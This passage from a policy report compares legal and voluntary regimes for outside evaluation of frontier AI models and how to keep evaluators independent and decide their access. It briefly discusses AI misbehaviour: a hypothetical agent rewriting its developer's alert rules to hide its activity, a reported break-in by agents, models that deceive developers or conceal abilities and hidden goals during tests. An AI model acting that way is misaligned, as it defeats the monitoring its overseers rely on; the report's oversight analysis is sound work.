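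2. The developer opens whatever the decision names. This can include the weights, the source code, the machines that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it is running.
3. The developer removes any technical or other constraint that would materially impede the evaluation.
4. If the Commission asks, the developer switches off logging that would reveal which tests the evaluators ran.

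Uuk had also asked for an explicit right to test versions of a model without its safeguards, but the final rules don't include one. The clause on employee-level access probably covers these versions, because some of a developer's employees normally use them, though a reluctant developer could dispute this. The rules also set no minimum length for an evaluation.

A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. The Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026, but for models on the market before August 2025 they begin in August 2027. Before fining a company, the Commission has to send it the preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply, which may run to 50 pages plus annexes.

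In an emergency, the Commission can act before it opens proceedings, and can keep a model off the market. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage, for instance to health or safety, and a prima facie finding that the company has broken the Act. The Commission therefore could not use this power against a developer that followed every rule and still produced a dangerous model. It would have to rely on Article 93 instead, which lets it require a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and it would probably need to complete an evaluation first. Uuk wanted emergency measures to remain available once proceedings had begun, but the final text still allows them only beforehand.

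Uuk also pointed out that the draft mentioned periodic penalty payments, which are fines that grow until a company complies, without giving grounds or amounts for them. The final text doesn't specify the grounds or amounts either. This matters most for access, because a rich developer racing its rivals might prefer a single fine to letting the supervisor inspect its weights.

Even so, no American law or bill gives a public authority such a clear right to the weights. But the right has no effect until the Commission decides to use it, and no inspector is on site in the meantime. The Commission also needs people who know what to do with the weights.

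#### The code of practice

The EU's routine requirement for outside testing is in its July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models. Companies choose whether to sign the code. Signatories can use it to show that they meet the AI Act's duties, while other companies, such as Meta, have to show this another way.

The code requires signatories whose models pose systemic risk to bring in qualified independent evaluators as well as test the models themselves. A company can skip the outside evaluation if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early and couldn't find anyone qualified. The second exception could become important because there are few qualified evaluators and every large developer wants the same ones.

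Signatories must invite evaluators but can choose which ones, so no particular evaluator has a right of access. The code also requires companies to report serious incidents to the AI Office within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm.

### California and New York require reports

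California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and places the most requirements on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also report on each new model when they release it.

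Some information goes only to the state. Developers report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Every three months, large developers also send the Office a summary of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of models. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including when a developer breaks a promise in its framework.

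*Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026) explains the reasoning behind California's law. AI changes so fast that detailed rules may turn out to be wrong, but waiting leaves people exposed. California therefore lets companies design their own precautions, makes them disclose the evidence, and uses what it learns to write better rules later. This is a sensible way to begin, but the law does far more to secure disclosure than to check it. It gives no official the right to enter a developer's offices or test its models, so the state relies heavily on what the company reports and on employees willing to contradict it, whom the law protects from retaliation. Singer and colleagues themselves say that California needs a stronger system of evaluation and assessment.

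California took a step towards regulating AI auditors in 2026. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes two new laws. Under SB 813, a state agency is to convene working groups on standards for auditors. AB 1405 sets up a public register and bars anyone not on it from auditing AI. Neither law appears to make developers hire an auditor. Virginia has only told a legislative commission to recommend a licensing scheme.

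New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, rather than California's 15 days, which gives officials a better chance of acting while the incident is still under way. The reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Like California, New York will rely mostly on information that developers send it.

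### Illinois makes audits compulsory

Illinois has gone further with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which requires developers with revenue above $500 million to have an independent audit every year from January 2028. According to the Transparency Coalition, the Act also sets rules on what the auditor may see, how long the company must keep the results and what it must publish. Its other requirements resemble California's and include a published safety framework and a report before each new model.

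An audit can catch problems that a reporting duty misses. A developer that wrongly believes its monitoring is complete would repeat the mistake in its report to California, but an auditor might find the gap in the logs.

The Transparency Coalition compares these auditors to accounting firms, which stake their reputations on every company they approve. It cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving Enron's accounts. The example also suggests that fear of ruin isn't always enough to keep auditors careful, since it didn't stop Andersen from approving those accounts.

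### The FRONTIER Act and other bills in Congress

No federal law yet requires outside inspection of frontier models. The most detailed proposal is the House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. Under the bill, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would run the inspection system. The bill grew out of an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares that draft with the state laws.

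The July text applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and sorts their developers by size. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue over the past three years and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A large developer would have to publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit of whether it follows that framework. The auditor would have access to all reasonably necessary records, systems and staff, but the developer could insist that the auditor work on its premises and take no notes. Because the audit checks whether a developer follows its own framework, a developer with a weak framework could pass easily.

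Requirements would be stricter for "very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same three years. They would have to hire an organisation licensed by the Under Secretary to judge whether their precautions are good enough, including precautions for models that only their own staff use. The organisation would report at least every six months, and the government would receive each report at the same time as the developer. The developer would then have 14 days to tell the organisation what it would fix.

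The bill defines "good enough" as a level of precaution at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is a strange thing to ask an auditor to judge, because two competent organisations could agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about how much a future medical discovery is worth. A developer could also argue that a very useful model justifies exposing people to considerable risk without their consent.

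Other provisions give the system some force.

- Developers would report critical safety incidents to the Under Secretary within 72 hours. These include theft of the weights, loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.
- A licensed organisation that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use.
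- Most violations would cost up to $1 million each, and every day would count as a separate violation. The US attorney general could sue, as could state attorneys general who opted in.
- Nobody could sue a licensed organisation over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, unless its wilful misconduct caused a death or serious injury. It could lose its licence, though, if the models it approved proved inadequately protected and it had failed to point out the problem.

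The power to suspend a model partly addresses the risk that an official will receive a warning and do nothing. The bill would put the warning in writing and name the person who must consider it, but would not require the Secretary to act.

The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them. This flaw may grow with time, because as training becomes more efficient, developers will be able to build dangerous models with less computing power and money, and some of those models would fall below the thresholds.

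The timetable is also slow. Commerce would have 180 days to write its rules. Very large developers would have a year to hire a licensed organisation, starting when an organisation with spare capacity received its licence. If Congress passed the July text in January 2027 and Commerce took the full 180 days, the first compulsory assessments would begin after July 2028.

#### Where the bills stand

The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on 23 July. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic co-sponsor, wanted to add language on containing models and advance the bill in September (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). But no AI bill had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). OpenAI backed only parts of the bill in September. This was the first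 time the company had supported a federal requirement for outside assessment, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

Much of the early opposition concerned state law. The advocacy group ARI objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the July version would override state safeguards and gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. Trahan has since produced a revised version that leaves stronger state laws in place. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Obernolte has not formally joined it, so a bill that began with bipartisan support has lost its Republican co-leader.

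Two competing bills appeared at the start of December. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act, a draft with one Republican and two Democratic sponsors, the strongest of the three. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before any internal or external use, and would allow the government to limit how fast a developer's models improve. Its biggest problem, they say, is that most of its measures would take 18 months to come into effect. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before each release but would leave the assessment to independent organisations. All three bills will lapse if they haven't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

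### The White House accord

While Congress debates, the Trump administration relies on voluntary agreements. A 2026 executive order set up a voluntary government review of frontier models before release and ruled out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" (California Insider, *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models*). In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House that contained four commitments but no dates. The dates came in December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

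Each company has agreed that by 31 December 2026 it will set up an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to have convened an independent board committee to review compliance.

The accord's great merit is that it should bring auditors into some of the most important companies a year before Illinois law does. But the pledges have no legal force and set no date for the auditors to finish. The published list of deadlines also doesn't specify what an auditor may see or who will read the report. A company could meet the deadline by signing a contract on 30 December for a short review of documents it had picked itself. The deadline for bringing in auditors also falls a month before companies need to have any standards to audit.

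Voluntary arrangements can also put considerable pressure on developers. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would in effect make the administration's current practice official, which suggests that developers don't feel free to ignore the White House. In August five Democratic senators complained that this oversight was unpredictable and its standards opaque, according to the Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand's *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). Their complaint is reasonable, though as members of the opposing party they also have political reasons to make it. Under the EU's rules a developer gets a written decision and a chance to reply before any fine. A company that receives an informal request from the White House gets neither, so formal legal powers could benefit developers too.

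### The instruments compared

For a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion, the EU's maximum fine is $1.5 billion. The FRONTIER Act's maximum of $1 million a day would come to $365 million over a year. California's maximum for a single violation is $1 million, about ten minutes of that developer's revenue, so publicity probably deters the company more than the fine does.

| Instrument | Who it covers | Who looks inside | Access owed | Main reports owed | If the developer refuses | Date of effect |
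|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU | The AI Office or experts the Commission appoints | Whatever the decision names, up to weights and employee-level access | Documents on request; serious incidents if the model poses systemic risk | Fine of up to 3% of world turnover or €15 million | Fines since August 2026; August 2027 for older models |
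| EU code of practice | Signatories with systemic-risk models | Evaluators the company picks | Enough for an adequate evaluation | Incidents within 2 to 15 days | Harder to show that it complies with the Act | Since 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties start at $500 million in revenue | Nobody | None | Framework, model reports, incidents within 15 days, internal-use summaries | Up to $1 million per violation of the reporting duties | 1 January 2026 |
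| New York RAISE Act | Similar to California | Mostly nobody; a state office reads reports | None comparable to the EU's | Similar to California, with incidents within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits start at $500 million in revenue | An independent auditor | Access set by the Act for the audit | Framework, model reports, audit results | Breach of state law | Audits from January 2028 |
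| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, over three years | An auditor the company picks | Records, systems and staff needed to check compliance | Audit report, incidents within 72 hours, internal-use summaries | Up to $1 million a day | A bill; one year after it becomes law |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Over $5 billion and at least $10 billion, over three years | An organisation with a federal licence | The same, unredacted, to judge whether precautions are adequate | The above, plus an assessment every six months | Up to $1 million a day | A bill; one year after the first suitable licence |
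| White House accord | Six companies | An auditor the company hires | Not in the published deadlines | Not in the published deadlines | No legal penalty | Auditors hired by 31 December 2026 |

### A worked case

Larkspur is an imaginary American AI developer in March 2028. It trained its models with more than 10²⁶ operations and sells one of them in Europe, where it signed the code of practice. It earned $2 billion last year and $4 billion over the past three years, and spent $11 billion on AI development in those three years. Its engineers also use a stronger model that it has never released. They discover that an agent running on it has rewritten the company's alert rules to hide its own activity. Nobody outside the company has suffered harm.

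California would expect a report to its Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, but only if the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Larkspur makes that judgement itself. If it decides that the agent made a mistake rather than deceived anyone, the state may learn nothing until the next quarterly summary, if then. New York would expect a report within 72 hours, but it would also depend on Larkspur's account of what happened.

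In Illinois, Larkspur has to give an auditor access. A good auditor would ask for the monitoring records and might well find the altered rules. But the audit is annual, so this could happen months after the event.

The European Commission could demand the most from Larkspur, but it might not know that it had a reason to. The AI Act defines a serious incident mainly by the harm it causes, so Larkspur probably has nothing it must report. If an employee told the AI Office, the office could request documents and then order access to the released model, including its weights and everything that staff can reach. Larkspur would probably resist giving access to the stronger model, arguing that it had never put that model on the European market.

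Suppose also that the July version of the FRONTIER Act had become law in January 2027. Larkspur would have to report to the Under Secretary within 72 hours, though this duty would depend on the same judgement about catastrophic risk as in California. Its yearly auditor could examine the logs and interview the engineers, but only to check whether Larkspur had followed its own framework. If the framework didn't cover protecting alert rules, the auditor might have no violation to record.

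Larkspur, with $4 billion in revenue over three years, would fall just short of the "very large" category. If a good year took it above $5 billion, it would have to hire a licensed organisation, even though the agent would be no more dangerous than before. That organisation could examine the unreleased model and declare Larkspur's precautions inadequate, whatever the company's framework said. At either size, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the stronger model, but only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk.

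Larkspur would have no obligations under the White House accord because it never signed. If it had signed, it would have an auditor by now, but it would not have to show the auditor the altered rules under the published deadlines.

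## Selecting evaluators and keeping them independent

The White House accord commits six companies to bringing in outside auditors, but it doesn't define who qualifies as one. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. The point holds even though Desai runs an audit firm that would gain from stricter rules.

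For now, developers choose their own evaluators. OpenAI picked its four assessors, and Anthropic picked METR, SecureBio and Accenture and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Anthropic wants evaluators with expertise in frontier models, including how tests of them go wrong. It also wants them to be independent, meaning they hold no equity in the company and don't depend on it financially or operationally. These criteria are sensible, but Anthropic applies them itself and can decline to invite an evaluator back. The best evidence on whether this control matters comes from factories in western India.

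### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to commission a yearly environmental audit. The factory chose and paid the auditor, who sent pollution readings to the state regulator. The rules were strict on paper. Audit teams needed science or engineering degrees and new certification every two years, no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certification.

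In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system. They randomly assigned about half of the 473 eligible factories in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions to the new system for two years and left the rest under the old one. The new system had four parts.

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that one.
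2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit. Factories under the old system reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, which was less than a proper audit of most of them would have cost.
3. Staff from engineering colleges re-checked a random 20% of the readings. They came unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
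4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the more accurate half 52,500.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they looked plausible and attracted little attention. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. About six months after the last audits, average pollution from factories under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the comparison group, and the dirtiest factories had made the largest cuts.

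Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and fifteen in the second. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself, they still found more truthful reporting when the factory no longer chose or paid the firm and someone might re-check its work. The new system had therefore not simply attracted more honest firms. Because all four parts of the system were introduced together, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed.

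### What carries over to AI

An AI evaluator that the developer chooses has the same reason to be lenient as the Gujarat auditors did, because a reputation for leniency helps it win the next invitation. The experiment also gives reason not to rely on certificates and rotation, since Gujarat required both and auditors still reported false readings.

The re-checks are harder to copy. A second team with the same instrument can find out within days whether a sulphur dioxide reading is right, but no instrument measures how likely a model is to sabotage its developer, and two competent, honest teams may disagree about it. Re-checks could work for narrower questions, such as whether a monitoring system catches a given set of bad transcripts. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators verify or refute specific safety claims by the developer, and a second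 team could repeat such a check.

Supervisors could also test evaluators by planting faults. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical paper by Rahman in which whoever hires an inspector secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. In AI, this might mean breaking one alert rule in a developer's monitoring system before the evaluators arrive. A few people at the developer would have to know and keep quiet.

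Gujarat also had two advantages that AI supervisors lack. It had 42 audit firms in the first year, enough for a lottery, whereas few organisations can evaluate a frontier model. The regulator could also close a factory or have its electricity cut off, which gave factories a reason to clean up once auditors reported their readings honestly. Without that threat, better audits might have made the records more accurate without reducing pollution. Similarly, an honest evaluation of an AI model will change little if nobody who reads it can make the developer act.

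### Who pays the evaluator

Private evaluators have three different policies on funding. METR has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it can't accept donations from employees of frontier companies. It relies on donations from foundations, individuals and pooled charitable funds, with some support from AISI and a small contract with the EU's AI Office. It does accept "significant free tokens" (free use of the companies' models) for its research, engineering and evaluations.

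METR's rule on gifts from lab employees used to be looser. In an earlier fundraising post, Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, wrote that it was open to gifts from individual employees, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. Barnes described METR as "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives" and gave the example of free model access, which several companies provided even when METR was not evaluating anything for them.

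A company that took offence at a report could withdraw this access, which would hurt METR's research as well as its evaluations. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* includes companies being "keen to work with us" and giving METR the access it needed among the things that would decide whether METR did more evaluations itself. METR therefore depends on good relations with companies for its work, though not for its salaries. Anthropic's own test rules out evaluators that are operationally dependent on the company, and an evaluator that uses a large amount of free computing has to explain why it passes.

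According to *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research generally charges the organisations it works for a fair market price, because it wants evaluation to become a proper industry. It refuses any fee that depends on the result, and any grant or investment from those organisations outside the contract.

Transluce falls between the two. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* allows it to charge developers for evaluations if it discloses the payment, though it had not charged any by November 2026. It also accepts gifts from developers' employees. In 2025, 38% of its revenue came from employees of two companies whose models it might evaluate, 32% from Anthropic's and 6% from OpenAI's. These were all unrestricted donations from the employees' personal holdings. Transluce deserves credit for publishing the figures, but METR's ban on such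 gifts is the safer rule.

Refusing payment also has drawbacks. Barnes explained that METR has to compete with the AI companies for researchers, and that its fundraising limited its hiring. Philanthropy may not be enough to fund permanent evaluation of every frontier developer. The Gujarat results also suggest that payment isn't the main problem, since auditors under the new system earned nearly twice the usual fee and told the truth more often. Apollo's fees would cause much less concern if someone other than the developer chose Apollo and paid it.

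### A pooled fund or a clearinghouse

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund. Each might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. On mid-2025 figures, that was roughly $10 million to $50 million for a top company, close to what a large listed American company pays its financial auditors. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society, and the fund would select and pay the assessors. It would move assessors between companies after a set period and give them a protected channel for reporting interference.

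As in the Gujarat scheme, the fund would choose and pay the assessors, so developers would not do either directly. But it could not force a company to give assessors access. A developer could pay its share and then reject the chosen assessor as a security risk. If companies can also stop contributing whenever they like, the people running the fund will have to consider the risk of losing a company's money each time they assign it a demanding assessor.

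A second proposal, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), calls for a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors, collect fees from developers that opt in, and assign an auditor to each job. It would have private firms do the technical work under a public body's oversight, partly because, it argues, recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent and less able to rely on their own expertise.

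The clearinghouse could give auditors more authority than a private fund could, and it would try to help new firms enter the market. However, the argument about the Supreme Court also applies to the clearinghouse. If partisan pressure on federal agencies is growing, a federal body that decides who audits Anthropic or OpenAI will face it too. Randomly assigning auditors from a qualified list would leave officials less room for favouritism, though they would still control the list. Because the fees are optional, the developers that most need an auditor may not join.

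### What the AI Evaluator Forum asks for

Neither body exists yet, so evaluators have to protect their independence through the terms they negotiate. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that includes METR, published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* on 18 September 2026, six days after Altman's pledge. It sets five conditions. More than a hundred people signed the letter, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League and the former NSA official Vinh Nguyen.

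1. Evaluators are meaningfully independent, keep full editorial control, and disclose and reduce conflicts of interest. No frontier company owns or governs them or does other significant business with them, and none of their pay depends on what they find.
2. Each company hosts several evaluation organisations with different viewpoints and expertise, and lets them say publicly where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
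3. Evaluators are open about their methods, access, terms and findings, with only limited redaction, and can speak directly to the company's board.
4. The company can't retaliate over unflattering findings, whether by suing or by other means, and evaluators have funding that will continue even if their findings are unwelcome.
5. Evaluators have access equivalent to that of the company's own highly privileged staff, with exceptions for sensitive data that belongs to customers and other third parties.

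The ban on other business will probably affect large consultancies most, because they sell many services to many clients. It addresses the weakness that Koivula and Tlaie see in the Enron case, where Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the company it was auditing. The fourth condition will be hard to meet without something like a pooled fund, because an evaluator that depends on fees from a few developers can't count on its income if it criticises one of them.

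The letter is not binding, so developers can agree to some of the conditions and ignore others. Its signatories want somebody to standardise and enforce such terms.

### Which conflicts should disqualify an evaluator

The Forum also has a longer standard, AEF-1, which METR, Transluce and SecureBio have begun to use. It includes a checklist that evaluators fill in for each evaluation. Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher who has written two essays criticizing the Forum, thinks the checklist has many loopholes. One question is whether anyone on the evaluation works for the developer or a direct competitor "simultaneously". Bak-Coleman (2026) notes in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that someone who left the developer last month, or has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no.

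One of METR's evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic during METR's autumn assessment of the company. The checklist recorded no simultaneous employment and didn't require METR to disclose the talks, though METR did mention them among its disclosures. A researcher who had recently moved from OpenAI to METR worked on a report that covered OpenAI, and that report's checklist doesn't mention the move.

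Medicine and science have long dealt with these problems. The journal *PNAS* asks authors to declare interests from the previous four years. Two American heart associations treat a tie to a competing manufacturer as relevant when a panel writes treatment guidelines, and a member with such a tie may join the discussion but not vote. AEF-1 bars the developer from controlling its evaluator but, according to Bak-Coleman, does not expressly bar a competitor from doing so. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's assessors. If Anthropic still has the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

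Conflict-of-interest rules can also miss relatives' shares. AEF-1 covers shares that a spouse or dependant holds, but Bak-Coleman finds nothing in the checklist that would reveal a sibling's shares. Among relatives, Transluce's policy also covers only spouses, partners and dependants, and it removes people with a significant interest of this kind from the evaluation.

Most of these gaps would be easy to close if the rules treated disclosure and disqualification separately. An evaluator could disclose every job, contract and job offer from the past four years without losing any staff. Disqualification should be narrower, because frontier developers trained many of the people who understand frontier models. A reasonable minimum would exclude anyone who holds shares in the developer or a direct competitor, is discussing a job with either, or worked on the system being evaluated. It would also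 require people to wait before joining a company they had just assessed. OpenAI says its protocols for embedded assessors already include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods.

Bak-Coleman raises a further conflict of interest that no form can deal with, which is that evaluators hope to be invited back. This affects every evaluator that depends on invitations, even one that takes no money and employs nobody with shares. Only a right of access or an outside body that assigns evaluators would remove it.

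### The dispute over a shared circle

The other complaint is about the field as a whole. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces links between AI companies, evaluators and charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put a lot of money into AI safety. Wealthy donors invest in AI companies and fund the charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. The head of Guidelight, a Forum member, previously worked for OpenAI and for Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds also support METR. A METR board member was a founding adviser to Transluce.

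Bak-Coleman then applies METR's own test, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would trust the assessment materially less. Bak-Coleman suggests that if oil companies' investors had funded the bodies that inspected those companies, few people would call the bodies independent.

Personal ties between evaluators and AI companies add to the suspicion. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety official who recently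 joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended.

According to Curi, the field's defenders say that AI research has always been small and close-knit, and that people who have worked at frontier labs are well suited to judging what models can do. This is a good argument against requiring evaluators to have no ties, because someone who has never seen a large training run will struggle to notice what is missing from a developer's account of one. It is a weaker argument against requiring full disclosure, since people in a small field can still list their ties.

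The critics also say that evaluators are friends with developers, which would make them too lenient, and have ties to a movement that worries about AI catastrophe, which would make them too alarmed. METR's published record doesn't clearly show either bias. It found one of Anthropic's risk reports inadequate in May 2026 and was more favourable about the next. Two reviews are too few to rule out bias, but critics who allege it haven't pointed to a finding that METR softened or exaggerated.

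A shared outlook may have more effect on which questions evaluators choose. People who entered the field because they feared losing control of AI will look hard for scheming and may give less time to discrimination or consumer fraud. There are exceptions, such as Transluce, which has published an evaluation of how models handle mental health topics. The Forum's second condition is the best remedy, because evaluators with different backgrounds are less likely to overlook the same things. It would work better if some of them also had different funders.

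Evaluators also need to be seen as independent, because a sound evaluation will achieve little if the official who has to act on it distrusts the people who wrote it. Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives already think the existing groups are too close to the top companies.

### Showing competence without shrinking the field

There is no agreed way yet to tell whether an AI evaluator is competent. Huo (2026) found many questions about the state of the science and the field's independence in an NPR report, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Desai distinguishes technical evaluators, who understand how models behave and how people attack them, from assurance professionals, who know how to test a company's controls and weigh evidence. A team judging whether a developer monitors its agents properly needs both kinds of skill.

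Accreditation would give buyers and officials a minimum standard for evaluators. Koivula and Tlaie would first select evaluators with a track record in red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and strong internal security, then add formal accreditation once the field has agreed on standards. Without some minimum standard, a developer can meet its obligations by hiring a cheap firm that asks easy questions.

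But strict accreditation could leave almost nobody to do the work. Companies could then rely more often on the EU code's exception for a shortage of qualified evaluators, and the FRONTIER Act's first assessments would come even later. Heavy paperwork also favours large accounting and consulting firms, which have departments for it, over nonprofits with a few dozen researchers. Evaluators also have difficulty building a track record when developers decide who gets access to their models.

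The risk depends on what accreditation covers. A specialist like SecureBio could get a licence for a single task, such as testing whether models help with biological weapons, without having to know how to audit a board. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes grading audits by how much assurance they give, and a newer firm could start with the less demanding grades. An accrediting body could also grant provisional licences and renew them based on how well evaluators do on planted faults and repeated tests. This would measure what evaluators find, while the degrees that Gujarat's auditors held did not show whether they would report what they found.

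### An auditor of auditors

After the Enron scandal, the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 put the auditors of listed companies under the supervision of a private nonprofit, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The board decides who may audit these companies, investigates bad audits and imposes fines. The Federation of American Scientists cites this system as a model for AI, and the FRONTIER Act includes a similar power to withdraw an assessor's licence.

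The accounting board would be a useful model for AI, but it leaves the original conflict of interest in place because listed companies still pay their auditors. Three former heads of the SEC supported making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't adopt the idea. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors. An overseer can penalize auditors for bad audits, but it does much less to reduce their wish to keep a client.

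| Arrangement | Who picks the evaluator | Who pays | Who checks the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluation in late 2026 | The developer | Donors for METR; generally the client for Apollo Research | No standing body |
| Koivula and Tlaie's pooled fund | The fund | Developers, possibly with donors | The fund at first, an accreditation body later |
| Federation of American Scientists' clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | Developers that opt in | The clearinghouse, with government oversight |
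| US accounting | The audited company | The audited company | A board that can fine or bar auditors |
| Gujarat experiment | Researchers, by lottery | A central fund | Engineering colleges, which re-measured 20% of readings |

A clearinghouse with the accounting board's powers would cover all three columns if the law also required developers to admit the evaluator the clearinghouse sent. The labs' planned Standards Authority would be a much weaker choice, because the developers that founded it would certify their own inspectors.

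## Setting how much of the model an evaluator may see

An evaluator with a right of access still has to specify what it wants to see, and it should request only what its task requires. To check whether a lending model treats men and women alike, the evaluator needs thousands of the model's decisions but no access to the model's internals. To check whether a model pursues a hidden goal, it may need samples of the training data. To answer questions about the monitoring alerts, it needs the company's logs. Asking for more takes up the developer's staff time, increases the risk of leaks and gives a reluctant company an easy reason to refuse.

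### Starting from the claim

Apollo Research proposes that evaluators check specific claims by the developer. This also helps to settle what evaluators should see, because they can suppose that a claim is false and ask where the evidence of that would appear.

A model's outputs can sometimes show that a developer's claim about it is false. If a developer says that its model can't write working attack code, one working attack from the model refutes the claim. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, consider output tests good enough to show that a model has an ability or to establish bounds on its bias, but not to show that it has no hidden objective. A model that conceals its objective whenever it is tested produces the same test results as a model with nothing to conceal, so more tests of the same kind won't distinguish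 them.

The table gives a starting point for six common questions. Activations are the numbers that each layer of a neural network passes to the next while the network computes an answer.

| Question | What the evaluator needs | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model treat two groups differently? | Its outputs for many inputs that the evaluator picks | The difference is in the outputs |
| Can it help with a cyberattack? | A version without refusals, with safety filters off, and its raw chain of thought | A refusal hides what the model could have done |
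| Is it hiding an ability? | Permission to train it on a few correct answers | Training can bring back the hidden performance |
| Does it pursue a goal nobody intended? | Samples of training data, and activations | The model may behave well in every test |
| Do the answers come from the input the evaluator sent? | Numerical scores and activations | A bare yes or no shows nothing about its origin |
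| Does the company monitor all its internal agents? | Logs, permission settings and interviews with staff | The answer is in the company's records |

### Three levels of access to a model

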